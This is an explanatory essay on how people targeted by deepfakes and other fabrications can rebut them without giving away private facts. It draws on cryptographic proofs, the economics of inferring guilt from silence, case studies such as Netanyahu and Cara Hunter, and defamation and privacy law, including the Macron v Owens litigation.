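# Disproving fabricated content without revealing private facts

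## What a person must show to disprove a fabrication

A fabrication is content that falsely shows or describes a real person. Many fabrications today are deepfakes, which are video, images or audio generated or altered with AI. A doctored photograph is also a fabrication, and so is a genuine photograph of one woman presented as a photograph of another. The person a fabrication depicts is its target, and the evidence the target offers against it is a rebuttal. Rebuttals tend to consist of private facts, because often only the target, or the target and a doctor, knows how the target's real life differs from the invented version.

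Suppose a fake video shows Ana in a hotel in city A at 21:00 on 3 March. She was at a clinic 400 km away at the time and does not want to say so. A copy of the appointment record would disprove the video, but it would also reveal the clinic visit to anyone who read it. If she says nothing, some people will take her silence as an admission. She faces this choice even if the video's maker did not know about the clinic.

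### Three different things to prove

Ana has to show that a false record is false. Discussions of deepfakes often confuse this task with showing that a true record is true or that someone is a real, living person. Evidence that is sufficient for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

Genuine footage needs defending when someone calls it a deepfake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never recovered the device that recorded it and could not establish the video's digital history, and the defendant argued that AI might have produced it. The courts admitted the video based on the woman's testimony. To have this real recording accepted, she had to describe her body in court, and she also identified her bedroom,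 her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand.

A person may have to prove that they exist. In March 2026, during the second week of the Iran war, a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that his government was hiding it with AI video. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) describes what followed. Viewers of a genuine press briefing on 12 March thought they saw a sixth finger on his hand. Three days later Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held both hands up to the camera. Some viewers doubted that too, saying that the coffee should have spilled and that the screen on the counter seemed to show the year as 2024. Better evidence came from outside his office. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and the interior matched a video that a design studio had published the previous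 September. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their own analysis but established that the date on the screen was in 2026.

A prime minister has a press office and a café willing to help disprove a fabrication. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that verifying everything is exhausting and that "not everyone can afford doing it".

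One task can also require another. If Ana answers the hotel video with genuine footage of herself in the waiting room, she must also show that the footage is genuine, because, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) observes, viewers who worry about synthetic images may dismiss real ones. Appearing live on camera would prove that she is alive but would provide no evidence about 3 March.

### Fabrications with something to check, and without

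How hard it is to disprove a false record depends on which facts its maker stated or implied. The hotel video includes a time and a place, so one fact about Ana's whereabouts contradicts it. A forged deportation order, or a synthetic photograph of an arrest that never happened, implies a legal status. An official register can contradict that, though Ana might have to produce her immigration papers to do it.

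Altered content is even easier to disprove if the original survives. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer under arrest over a protest at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, apparently in tears. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same picture that morning, but with Levy Armstrong's expression neutral. Anyone could compare the two. Her attorney, who had been present, told The Intercept (2026) that she had been calm, and the next day, Fortune (2026) reported, she released her own video of the arrest. Google's SynthID, which looks for a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools leave in images, first flagged the picture as altered but gave different answers in later tests. Comparing the pictures was more reliable than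 using the detector, and Levy Armstrong gave up very little privacy because the government had already published the original.

A synthetic nude of Ana against a blank wall, with no hotel, clock or date to check, could come from any time in her adult life, so no alibi or hotel register can disprove it. The image still implies a claim, which George (2024) words in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* as "this is how this person's naked body looks". George argues that such images are false statements of fact, on which a woman can sue, and that their realism leaves her no room to disavow them. If George is right that the claim is factual, the evidence that would contradict it is Ana's actual body, and to present it she would have to expose herself as the fabrication pretended to.

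In Influence Capital's *I Was Deepfaked by a Classmate*, a woman describes AI nudes that a male classmate made in 2024 from a photograph of her and her friends celebrating the end of their exams. She writes that anyone who knows them can tell the images are fake, because their real bodies are very different from one another and the AI gave them all breasts of the same size. An employer or her grandparents might not be able to tell. The original photograph helps, because a clothed picture with the same faces and poses is good evidence of an edit. But the employer would have to see it next to the fake, and a nude generated from scratch may have no such original.

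Sometimes published pictures already show enough of a person's body to prove that a nude photograph is of someone else. In January 2019 a nude photograph circulated that supposedly showed the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Week's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez* recounts how a member of WikiFeet, a site for pictures of celebrities' feet, noticed that the woman in the photograph had unusually short toe bones, while published pictures showed that Ocasio-Cortez did not. Sydney Leathers, a webcam model, then confirmed that she was the woman in the photograph. The rebuttal therefore depended on an archive of pictures that most people do not have and on another woman publicly identifying herself in a nude photograph.

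In July 2024, opponents of Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. released a blurry clip, of unstated origin, of a man who looked like him snorting white powder. Police and the National Bureau of Investigation compared two features of the man's outer ear with the president's and found that they differed, according to the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files. This comparison can expose a face swap because a swap replaces only the area from eyebrow to chin and from ear to ear, leaving the ears of the person who was filmed. Detection tools were less helpful, giving mostly inconclusive results on the first, poor copy. On a better copy that appeared in August, one tool reported 67% confidence that someone had manipulated the face. The ear test is less useful against a model that generates the whole figure, since it can generate the ears too.

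Ana's social media profile may show her ears, but presumably not the parts of her body that a nude depicts. If she published a distinguishing detail, such as a scar that the woman in the image lacks, the next fabrication could include the scar. Another fabrication often follows. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that abusers can cheaply regenerate and modify such images after each removal, while doubt about the images' origin leaves the victim with part of the work of proving them false. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* cites a June 2026 finding by Canada's privacy commissioner against X Corp. and xAI. The commissioner repeated news estimates of about 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December 2025, and more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January, but declined to settle on an exact number.

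Disproving a sexual deepfake is a partial remedy at best. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) studied the software behind these images, including nearly 200 "nudifying" programs, and found that many of the images are visibly fake or even labeled as fake. They quote the creator of the best-known deepfake pornography site, who thought that women could simply say "It's not me" and suffer no damage. Ding and Suresh reject this, and George mentions a woman, Lia, whose employer fired her after seeing a fake video of her. Almost all the harm to Ana from the hotel video depends on people believing it, whereas a good part of the harm from a sexual image remains even when nobody does. Disproof is still worthwhile for people like the woman worrying about her employer and grandparents.

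### What a rebuttal gives away, and to whom

Ana's appointment record would reveal where she was and, because that was a clinic, something about her health. If the hotel video targets an account she runs under a pseudonym, a record in her legal name would also reveal her identity. She could rely instead on the friend who drove her there, but that would involve the friend, who may have reasons to stay out of it. Comparing her build or a birthmark with that of the woman in the video would expose her body.

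The demand for proof can also extend beyond the fabrication itself. After the Marcos clip appeared, his predecessor Rodrigo Duterte said that a negative hair-follicle test would be enough to "erase all doubts", according to Malaya, a Philippine newspaper. Such a test measures drug use over recent months, which has little bearing on who appears in an undated video, and a negative drug test in 2021 had not stopped the rumours. The presidential palace refused. According to the Manila Bulletin, a palace official said in April 2025 that people who had proved nothing had no right to demand the test. A president can refuse such a demand more easily than a teacher whose headmaster has just seen a fabricated clip.

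The harm from disclosing a private fact depends largely on who receives it. Ana might show the record to a single checker, such as a journalist or a notary, who then tells everyone else only that she was not at the hotel. She might upload it to a platform company, where staff or contractors may read it and a copy may remain. In a lawsuit, the judge and the other side would see it. If she publishes it, everyone learns about the clinic and she cannot take it back. The narrower disclosures require more trust, since the journalist's readers have only the journalist's word that the record exists. Because the hotel video was public, Ana needs to convince the public, and publishing the record would reach them directly but would also sacrifice the most privacy.

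### Four tools from cryptography

Technical methods for limiting disclosure mostly use the same few building blocks. In principle, they let Ana prove the fact that matters without revealing the rest of the record.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and any change to the file produces a completely different result. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", with a capital, begins with 185f8db3. If the clinic had published the hash of Ana's record in March, she could show in June that nobody had edited the record since. But a hash hides a short record poorly, because anyone who suspects what the record contains can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

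A digital signature is a code made from a file with the signer's secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the clinic signs the line "Ana, 3 March, 21:00" and Ana changes the hour to 20:00, the check fails, and she cannot make a new signature that passes without the clinic's secret key. A stranger can therefore confirm that the line came from the clinic without calling anyone, but also learns that the source is a clinic.

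A commitment lets someone fix a statement now and reveal it later. On 3 March Ana picks a long random number, hashes it together with the sentence "I am at the clinic", and posts the result. Others can't find the sentence by testing guesses, because they would also need the random number. Ana can later open the commitment by revealing both the sentence and the number. She can't open it to a different sentence, because existing computers cannot find one that produces the same hash.

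A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the standard toy example, Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. He takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and holds them out again. Ana says whether he swapped. They repeat this 20 times.

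Such a proof must have three properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds. If the colours differ, Ana is right every time. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover with a false statement almost always fails. If both balls were red, Ana could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance (1 in 2<sup>20</sup>) of being right 20 times in a row. *Zero knowledge* means that the friend learns only that the statement is true. He knows whether he swapped the balls, so he can predict every answer an honest Ana gives, and cannot learn from her answers which ball is red.

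For the hotel video, the hidden data would be a signed record of where Ana was. The proof would show that this record meets a yes-or-no condition, called a predicate, which might be "more than 100 km from the hotel at 21:00 on 3 March". The checker would learn that Ana was that far away, but not the clinic's address. The predicate itself is always revealed, so its wording matters. "Within 200 metres of this street corner" would give away the clinic's location, however good the mathematics. This method is of hardly any use against the undated nude, because Ana has no time or place to contradict and would not want a signed record of her body to exist.

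None of the four tools can show that data was true when someone signed it. They can show only that someone signed it, that it has not changed since, or that it meets a condition. Ana could have sealed "I am at the clinic" into a commitment while sitting in the hotel. If a receptionist types the wrong hour, the clinic's signature on it will still pass every check. A record from Ana's phone shows that the phone was 400 km away, but she might have lent it to her sister. A zero-knowledge proof makes such errors harder to catch because the checker never sees the record and cannot notice anything odd in it. The proof's value therefore depends on who signed the data and how they knew.

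## How staying silent comes to count against the target

If Ana leaves the hotel video unanswered, her clinic visit stays private, but some viewers will hold her silence against her.

### The harm of a forced denial

The philosophers Rini and Cohen argue in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) that a fabrication can wrong its target even if she denies it and everyone believes her. They call this wrong *illocutionary harm*, after the philosophical term for what people do by speaking, such as promising or denying. A person suffers it when others illegitimately compel her to perform a speech act she would rather not.

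Rini and Cohen illustrate this with a legend about Lyndon Johnson, which they think is almost certainly untrue. Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. His campaign manager objects that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he wants to make the man deny it. In their updated version, the rumour spreads as a deepfake. Most viewers realise it is probably fake, but comedians joke about it, journalists ask coded questions and opponents turn up at rallies in pig costumes. Eventually the politician calls a press conference and denies it on live television. Brigitte Macron, the French president's wife, has similarly had to go to court over a rumour that she was born male. Rini and Cohen think the politician in their example has been harmed even if every viewer accepts his denial at once.

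Rini and Cohen argue that compelling someone to speak abuses their capacity as a speaker, so the target suffers more than embarrassment and perhaps some damage to his reputation. They draw on the philosopher Rachel McKinney's work on "extracted speech", which deals mainly with coercion, such as pressure that drives innocent people to confess to crimes. The people who extract a false confession wrong the suspect even if no court relies on it.

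Some fabrications are especially hard to answer because their content is true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi was determined never to deny the relationship but did not feel brave enough to talk about it, so she avoided reporters for several years. Respectable publications left the subject alone as long as she did not raise it. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had released a deepfake of her announcing that she was a proud lesbian. The same publications would have reported the announcement as news unless she denied it, and she could not have denounced the video without also confirming or denying the rumour. Even perfect proof that she never recorded the video would not have helped, because people would still have asked whether the claim in it was true. Ana would be in a similar position if the forger had happened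 to place her in the clinic's waiting room, because she could truthfully call the video a fake but would have no alibi.

Rumours, forged letters and text messages from a stolen phone could always force people into such denials. In 2016, for example, someone cut one word from a speech by the governor of Jakarta, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. Rini and Cohen concede that deepfakes add nothing logically new, but they argue that deepfakes make such harms much easier to cause, so that jealous colleagues and bored teenagers can now do what once took a skilled forger. The news estimates of sexualised images that Canada's privacy commissioner repeated suggest that they were right.

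The comparison with a forced confession is limited, though, because nobody is detaining Ana. She can stay silent, and the pressure on her to respond to the video depends on how much silence would harm her.

### Why silence looks like an admission

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 how silence can reveal what people are withholding, even if nobody has a right to an answer. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains the argument with a crate of oranges. A buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100 oranges but cannot open it before paying. The seller need not state the number but faces stiff penalties for lying, and the buyer can count the oranges after delivery.

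Suppose that every number from 1 to 100 is equally likely and that the buyer pays a silent seller for the average, 50.5 oranges. Any seller with 51 or more then earns more by stating the number. Once those sellers do, the buyer knows a silent seller has at most 50 and will pay for only 25.5, so sellers with 26 to 50 speak up too. The average among the silent falls to 13, then to 7, and so on until only the seller with a single orange has no reason to speak. Economists call this *unraveling*. Unraveling goes this far only if the buyer can verify what sellers disclose, if disclosing costs them next to nothing, and if the buyer knows sellers have the information.

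Peppet, a law professor, applies the argument to privacy. Some American car insurers offer a discount to customers who let a device monitor their driving. Careful drivers have the most to gain from accepting, so an insurer may assume that anyone who refuses drives badly. Privacy law usually tries to protect people by giving them control over their information, but Peppet argues that this control does not help here, because a person who can disclose something can come under pressure to do so. He quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León and who expected everyone to join eventually, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

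Peppet considers three kinds of legal remedy, which he calls "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use" rules. A ban on asking may achieve little by itself, because people with good news will volunteer it. A ban on use is stronger. Benndorf's *Privacy and Economics* gives the example of a 2008 American law that stops insurers from using genetic information. A legislature could perhaps stop Ana's employer from holding her silence against her, but it could hardly stop everyone who saw the video from doing so.

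### One hundred accused people

An innocent person who is accused may have excellent evidence and a good reason to hide it. This makes accused people different from orange sellers, where the sellers with the least to show speak last.

Suppose that recordings accuse 100 people of some act, that 10 of them did it, and that the other 90 are targets of fabrications. Of the 90 innocent people, 63 have harmless alibis, such as a dinner with colleagues, and give them. The 37 who stay silent are the 10 who did it and 27 innocent people whose alibis are private or who have none. The 63 answers have raised the chance that any given silent person did it from 10% to 27% (10 in 37), even though the 27 innocent people did nothing to add to the suspicion.

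Now suppose someone invents a private proof that lets people show they were elsewhere without saying where. Of the 27 silent innocent people, 20 use it. That leaves 17 silent people, 10 of whom are guilty, so the guilty share rises to 59%. In general, if *g* guilty people and *s* innocent people stay silent, the guilty share is *g*/(*g* + *s*), which approaches 100% as *s* approaches zero.

The private proof clears the 20 innocent people who use it and more than doubles the suspicion on the 7 who do not. Innocent people still gain as a group, since the average suspicion across all 27 of them falls from 27% to about 15%. But many decisions depend on a threshold. An employer who dismisses anyone more likely than not to have done it would have kept all 37 silent people before the proof was invented, but would afterwards dismiss all 17 who stay silent, including the 7 who did nothing.

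Those seven might include someone who was asleep at home without a phone, and someone who objects to carrying a device that records their movements. Peppet wondered in The Health Care Blog's *The Quantified Self* (2011) whether people might one day be obliged to track themselves, since constant location tracking makes an alibi easier to prove. Others may be unsure of their own innocence. Rini and Cohen mention an experiment in which researchers showed participants doctored footage that made them appear to cheat at gambling. The participants were willing to sign confessions, and many invented plausible reasons why they might have cheated.

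The numbers also depend on how well the proof works. If 2 of the 10 guilty people can cheat it, perhaps by lending their phones to someone else for the evening, they clear themselves and the silent group falls to 15. Of those 15, 8 are guilty, which is still 53%.

If nobody can answer an accusation, an observer can learn nothing from silence. This is roughly true of an undated nude, because an innocent woman usually has no more evidence to offer than anyone else, and it gives her some protection. If some women began answering such images with doctors' certificates about their bodies, other women's silence would start to count against them.

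### Experiments on silence

The calculation assumes that observers reason correctly about who could have answered, but experiments suggest that they do so only in part. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), pairs of people played a game in which a sender either disclosed a piece of private information or said nothing, and a receiver then had to act. In theory, receivers should treat silence as bad news, so senders should disclose almost everything. Senders instead disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" of silence.

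People who judge a stranger's silence online rarely get such feedback, so they might be lenient with Ana too. But unlike the receivers in this game, who had no accusation in front of them, Ana's audience has seen a video.

Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann published a larger experiment in 2015, in which 204 people in Berlin played 15 rounds in groups of six. In each round every player received a different productivity, measured in points. A player could pay 100 points to reveal it and earn that many points, or conceal it and earn the average productivity of everyone who concealed theirs.

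In one version the six productivities were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607. If all six players conceal, each earns 483. The player with 607 does better by revealing, which leaves 507 after the fee. Without that player the average falls to 458, so the player with 582 should reveal too and earn 482. The same reasoning applies down to the player with 448, who earns 348 by revealing and only 324 by concealing alongside the player with 200. In theory, then, five of the six players (83%) reveal.

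With neutral instructions, 62% revealed. The player with 607 revealed 96% of the time, but the player with 448 only 35% of the time. Benndorf thinks this is because the player with 607 can see at once that revealing pays, while the player with 448 has to work out what four other people will do. The experiment also used two other sets of productivities, one in which one of the six players should reveal and one in which three should. Across all three sets, the theory predicts that 50% will reveal, and 41.4% did.

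Other groups played the same game with instructions that described productivity as the player's health and revealing it as buying a health certificate. Only 36.0% of these players revealed it. They had no real medical information to disclose, so the health wording alone seems to have made some of them more reluctant.

Both experiments found less disclosure than the theory predicts, but there are reasons to expect more of it outside the laboratory. Benndorf points out that the players chose simultaneously, so they had to guess what the others would do. When people act one after another, they can respond to what others have disclosed, as Ana could if she saw other targets producing alibis. In a follow-up experiment with almost no fee for revealing, disclosure rose dramatically, as the theory predicts. A private proof has a similar effect to a lower fee, because it spares its user most of the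 loss of privacy. If such proofs became common, the pressure on people without one would probably grow.

### Cara Hunter's silence

In April 2022, Cara Hunter was less than three weeks from an election to defend her seat in the Northern Ireland Assembly when a stranger asked her on Facebook whether she was the woman in a video going round on WhatsApp. The video was pornographic, and someone had put her face on another woman's body. People shared it thousands of times, and even members of her family began to believe it, as Hunter recalls in *How A Deepfake Almost Ruined My Political Career* (2024).

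Hunter considered responding to the video with a press release or a Facebook post, but her party advised her to ignore it, according to The Guardian's *‘It was extremely pornographic’* (2025). The party warned that a press release would put her name next to words like "pornography" and that, if 10,000 people knew about the video now, 100,000 would know afterwards. Hunter feared that people would take her silence as evidence that the video was genuine, but she followed the advice and tried to campaign as normal. She still had to deny it in private, first to an uncle who hammered on her door and then to her father.

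The police received a report on 17 April but could not pursue a criminal investigation under the law at the time, according to BBC News' *Creator of deepfake images of MLA yet to be found*. They also told Hunter that they lacked the technology to trace the video's source.

Hunter found the best evidence when she ran screenshots from the clip through reverse image search engines and discovered the original video, with the original woman's face. Anyone who compared the two could see that the clip was a face swap, and the comparison revealed nothing about Hunter's private life. But publishing this evidence during the campaign would have drawn more people to the clip and exposed another woman to an audience looking for a scandal.

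Hunter won by 14 votes and spoke publicly about the video afterwards. Nobody can say whether her earlier silence helped or hurt her, but her case shows a weakness in inferring guilt from silence. An observer who reasons like the orange buyer assumes that people with good evidence will show it. Hunter had a strong reason not to, because any answer would have drawn attention to the fake. A private proof of her whereabouts would not have solved this problem, since using it would have done the same.

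### When answering does not settle the matter

Benjamin Netanyahu had good reason to answer the March 2026 rumour that he was dead, because people had already read meaning into his absence. When he missed a military cabinet meeting on 11 March, one post asking why drew 486,800 views, according to Tuquero. His press briefing the next day led to the claim about a sixth finger.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, describes how automated and crowd-sourced tools made the doubts worse. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, labelled the briefing AI-generated, citing the six fingers, and later labelled the café video a deepfake. On 16 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself greeting people outdoors. Viewers noticed that his ring seemed to vanish in some frames, which Chowdhury attributes to a dropped frame rate or compression. Users writing X's Community Notes, which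 are meant to correct misleading posts, called this footage fake too. The next day Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and held up his hands again.

Chowdhury sent the café video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence. Three independent expert teams examined it with several kinds of detection software and concluded that it was very likely authentic. People online kept arguing about it. Tal Hagin, an analyst who teaches media literacy, told Chowdhury that people were starting from a conclusion and looking for evidence to fit it. When someone showed them there was no sixth finger, they moved on to the next supposed flaw.

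Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. That is hard to establish without a survey. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but such a count can include posts that mock or deny the rumour. It is safer to conclude only that four appearances in six days did not stop people from claiming that he was an AI fake.

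A buyer of oranges can open the crate and count them, but Netanyahu's viewers had no comparable way to check a video, so they could dismiss each new one. Signed records are meant to give viewers a way to check. If the records work, honest answers will become more convincing, and people who have no signed record to show will find it harder to stay silent.

Doubts about video also help guilty people, who can dismiss a genuine recording as AI once the public knows that realistic fakes exist. This advantage is called the "liar's dividend". Sam Gregory, the head of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have their footage validated in advance because they assume someone will challenge any damning evidence as AI-generated. False claims of fakery also weaken honest denials. If 10 of 100 accused people are guilty, all 100 can still say "that's a deepfake", so the words alone leave the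 chance of guilt at 10%. Someone who has heard guilty people say it before has a reason to ask Ana for proof.

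## Who has to prove what in court and under data-protection law

Viewers of the hotel video can ask Ana for proof, but no rule requires her to give it. Courts do have rules about who must prove what, and those rules can decide the case when there is little evidence. They have less effect on how much of her private life Ana must reveal, because each side in a lawsuit can usually demand documents from the other.

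### Defamation in the United States and England

Suppose Ana works for a city council, and a blogger posts the hotel video with a caption saying it shows her collecting a bribe from a building contractor. She sues him for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

In the United States, Ana would generally have to prove that the accusation is false. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986). The Philadelphia Inquirer had linked Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised a chain of shops selling beer and soft drinks, to organised crime. Pennsylvania law presumed that a defamatory statement was false and required the newspaper to prove it true. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove falsity to win damages. The majority accepted that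 some people would lose because they could not prove that a false statement was false, but it thought the opposite rule was worse because publishers might hold back true statements for fear of having to prove them.

Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the rule protects a character assassin who picks accusations nobody can check. He pointed out that records get lost, memories fade, and often there were no witnesses. The undated nude is this kind of accusation. The majority did not decide whether the rule protects speakers outside the media, and its reasoning does not cover purely private matters, so some plaintiffs may still find a state whose law makes the defendant prove truth.

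In England, a defendant who relies on truth must prove that the accusation is "substantially true" under section 2 of the Defamation Act 2013. If the judge finds the evidence on the bribe evenly balanced, Ana loses in America, and the blogger's truth defence fails in England. Ana must still prove serious harm to her reputation under section 1 of the Act, which might mean asking colleagues to testify about what they came to think of her.

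But an English judgment may be of little use against an American blogger. Under the federal SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. Ana could win in London without proving that the content was false, then have to prove it in Ohio to collect damages.

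She might hope to prove falsity without mentioning the clinic. An expert could analyse the video, and the court could order the hotel to hand over its guest list and corridor footage, which she could not get herself. The blogger might have to produce the original file and his messages with whoever made it. But American pre-trial disclosure, called *discovery*, applies to both sides. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 lets each side request any relevant material that is not legally privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. The blogger's lawyers would ask Ana, under oath, where she was at 21:00 on 3 March. If she defied an order to answer, the judge could penalise her or even dismiss her claim.

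In England, Ana's whereabouts matter only if the blogger pleads truth. If he doesn't defend the case at all, she can win without saying where she was that evening. If he pleads truth, the usual disclosure rules require her to list documents that damage either side's case. The appointment record damages his, so she would have to list it, and normally let him inspect it, even if she never meant to use it.

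Under Federal Rule 35, an American judge can also order a medical examination of a party whose physical condition is in dispute, if the other side shows good cause. A woman who sued over a synthetic nude and argued that her body looks different from the one in the image would risk such a request.

### The Macron case

Brigitte Macron's dispute with the American podcaster Candace Owens shows how much a plaintiff may offer to reveal. It concerns a false claim about Macron's sex and involves no synthetic media. According to the conspiracy theory summarised in Noovo Info's *Un juge américain restreint les poursuites des époux Macron contre la blogueuse* (2026), Brigitte Trogneux never existed, and her supposed brother Jean-Michel took on that identity after changing sex. A birth certificate cannot fully disprove this, because believers can accept the document and still deny that Macron is the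 person it names. The Macrons therefore need evidence that connects the child to the adult.

The theory had circulated in France for years before Owens took it up. In March 2024 she said she would stake her "entire professional reputation" on it, according to the opening of the *Complaint* (2025) by Clare Locke, the Macrons' American law firm. She released an eight-part series, *Becoming Brigitte*, in early 2025. The Macrons sued her and two of her companies in Delaware on 23 July 2025.

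Bloomberg Government's *French President Macron Sues Candace Owens for Defamation* (2025) explains that a plaintiff must prove a statement false however absurd it is, so the Macrons' 219-page complaint answers Owens's claims one by one. It includes childhood photographs and a newspaper clipping announcing Brigitte Macron's birth. City AM's *The Macrons’ biggest battle will be against US defamation laws* reports that it also gives her date and place of birth, 13 April 1953 in Amiens. All of this was in a court filing before any judge had considered whether the case could go ahead.

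As public figures, the Macrons must also prove "actual malice", meaning that Owens knew her statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This gives a plaintiff a reason to send evidence to the other side before suing, because a speaker who has seen good evidence can less easily claim an honest mistake. But sending evidence is risky. The Macrons' lawyers told Bloomberg that they had sent Owens several retraction demands, which she posted online and mocked. If Ana attached her appointment record to such a letter, the blogger could publish it.

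The couple also planned to present photographs and expert testimony at trial. Their lawyer, Tom Clare, said the testimony would be "scientific in nature", according to the BBC's *Macrons to offer 'scientific evidence' to US court*. He would not describe the scientific evidence but confirmed that pictures of Brigitte Macron pregnant and raising her children existed. No court had ordered her to produce any of this. Clare called it "incredibly upsetting" that she should have to give this kind of proof, and said she would have to do so "in a very public way", though as her lawyer he had reason to stress the burden on her.

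No court has assessed it yet, either. In September 2025, Owens's lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case. Their *Defendants' Opening Brief in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues that the Delaware court had no power over Owens, who lives in Tennessee, that France's three-month time limit for defamation had run out, and that Delaware was an unsuitable place for the case. The brief calls her series "opinion-based" and invokes the First Amendment, but it does not try to show that the claim about Brigitte Macron is true, which a defendant without the burden of proof does not need to do.

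On 27 October 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie ruled that his court lacked jurisdiction over Owens and dismissed every claim against her personally. The claims against her two companies, Candace Owens LLC and GeorgeTom Inc., remained. Noovo Info began its report by saying that Owens could not be held personally liable, which overstates the ruling. A court without jurisdiction over a person does not decide whether that person is liable, and another court may still hear the claim.

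The judge did not settle which time limit applies. Raw Story's *Candace Owens gloats she's in 'absolute best mood' despite Macron lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accepted Owens's argument that French law sets the deadline, whereas Noovo Info reports only that it might. Both say he asked for further argument. The French limit is normally three months but extends to a year for statements that attack someone over characteristics such as sex. *Becoming Brigitte* ended on 20 February 2025, five months before the Macrons sued, so the choice between the two limits could decide the case. Owens now maintains that the suit has nothing to do with sex or gender and concerns what she said about "MK Ultra and theft". If the three-month limit applies, the claims against the companies could fail too, and the court would never rule on whether what she told her audience was true.

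The Macrons then sued Owens in federal court in Tennessee, where she lives, on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Macrons File New Defamation Suit Against Candace Owens in Tennessee* (2026). In excerpts that Owens released, quoted in AsiaOne's *France's Macron and wife file new lawsuit against US podcaster Owens* (2026), they complain about a "grotesque" Brigitte doll that Owens used as a "prop to ridicule her appearance". Mockery alone is neither true nor false, so the Macrons will have to tie the doll to a factual claim. If that claim is about Brigitte Macron's sex, Owens could ask for a medical examination under Rule 35, although a judge might well think the photographs make one unnecessary.

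### Claims that do not depend on truth

Ana can avoid arguing about falsity by choosing a claim that doesn't depend on it, such as *misuse of private information* in English law. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the folk singer Loreena McKennitt sued a former friend over a memoir that described her private life. The friend could not defeat the claim by pointing out that McKennitt had called some passages untrue. Lord Justice Longmore wrote that the question was "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false".

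If the hotel video showed Ana in bed with someone, she could sue without telling the court whether it was real. The judge would ask whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what it shows and, if so, weigh her privacy against freedom of expression. A claim over the bribery video would probably fail at the first step, because taking a bribe from a contractor is hardly private. Judges also watch for defamation claims presented as privacy claims, particularly when the claimant wants an injunction before trial. English courts rarely grant one in defamation if the defendant says he will prove that what he published is true.

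American privacy law is less useful here because Ana would have to say whether what the video shows is true or false. A claim for public disclosure of private facts covers true information, while one for "false light", which some states do not recognise, covers false impressions. If she called the video false, she would again have to prove that it was.

Laws against intimate deepfakes help more. Section 66B of England's Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Parliament added in 2023, makes it an offence to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state without that person's consent. Because of the words "appears to show", prosecutors can bring the same charge whether the picture is real or synthetic. A woman in an undated nude image only has to say that people can recognise her in it and that she did not agree to its being shared, so nobody has to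 compare the picture with her body.

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 has separate offences for authentic images and for "digital forgeries", which it defines as intimate images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Whether an image is fake therefore affects the charge, but prosecutors can look for proof in the defendant's software, his prompts or the clothed photograph he started from. For images of adults, they must also show that he intended or caused harm, so the victim may have to talk about her distress or her finances. Platforms have a separate duty under the Act to remove such images, which does not depend on a criminal case.

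Brigitte Macron has had more success in France with cyberbullying law than with defamation law. She won a defamation case against two women who had spread the theory about her sex in a 2021 YouTube video, but the BBC reports that an appeal court overturned the judgment in 2025 on grounds of free expression, without finding the theory true. The Macrons appealed that ruling. *Candace Owens Reacts to Conviction of Brigitte Macron Harassers in France* (De Guzman, 2026) reports that a Paris criminal court convicted ten people of cyberbullying her with similar claims. Most received suspended jail terms. French cyberbullying law concerns repeated abuse that makes the victim's life or health worse, so the prosecution did not need scientific evidence about her sex. Her daughter testified about the effect of the abuse on her.

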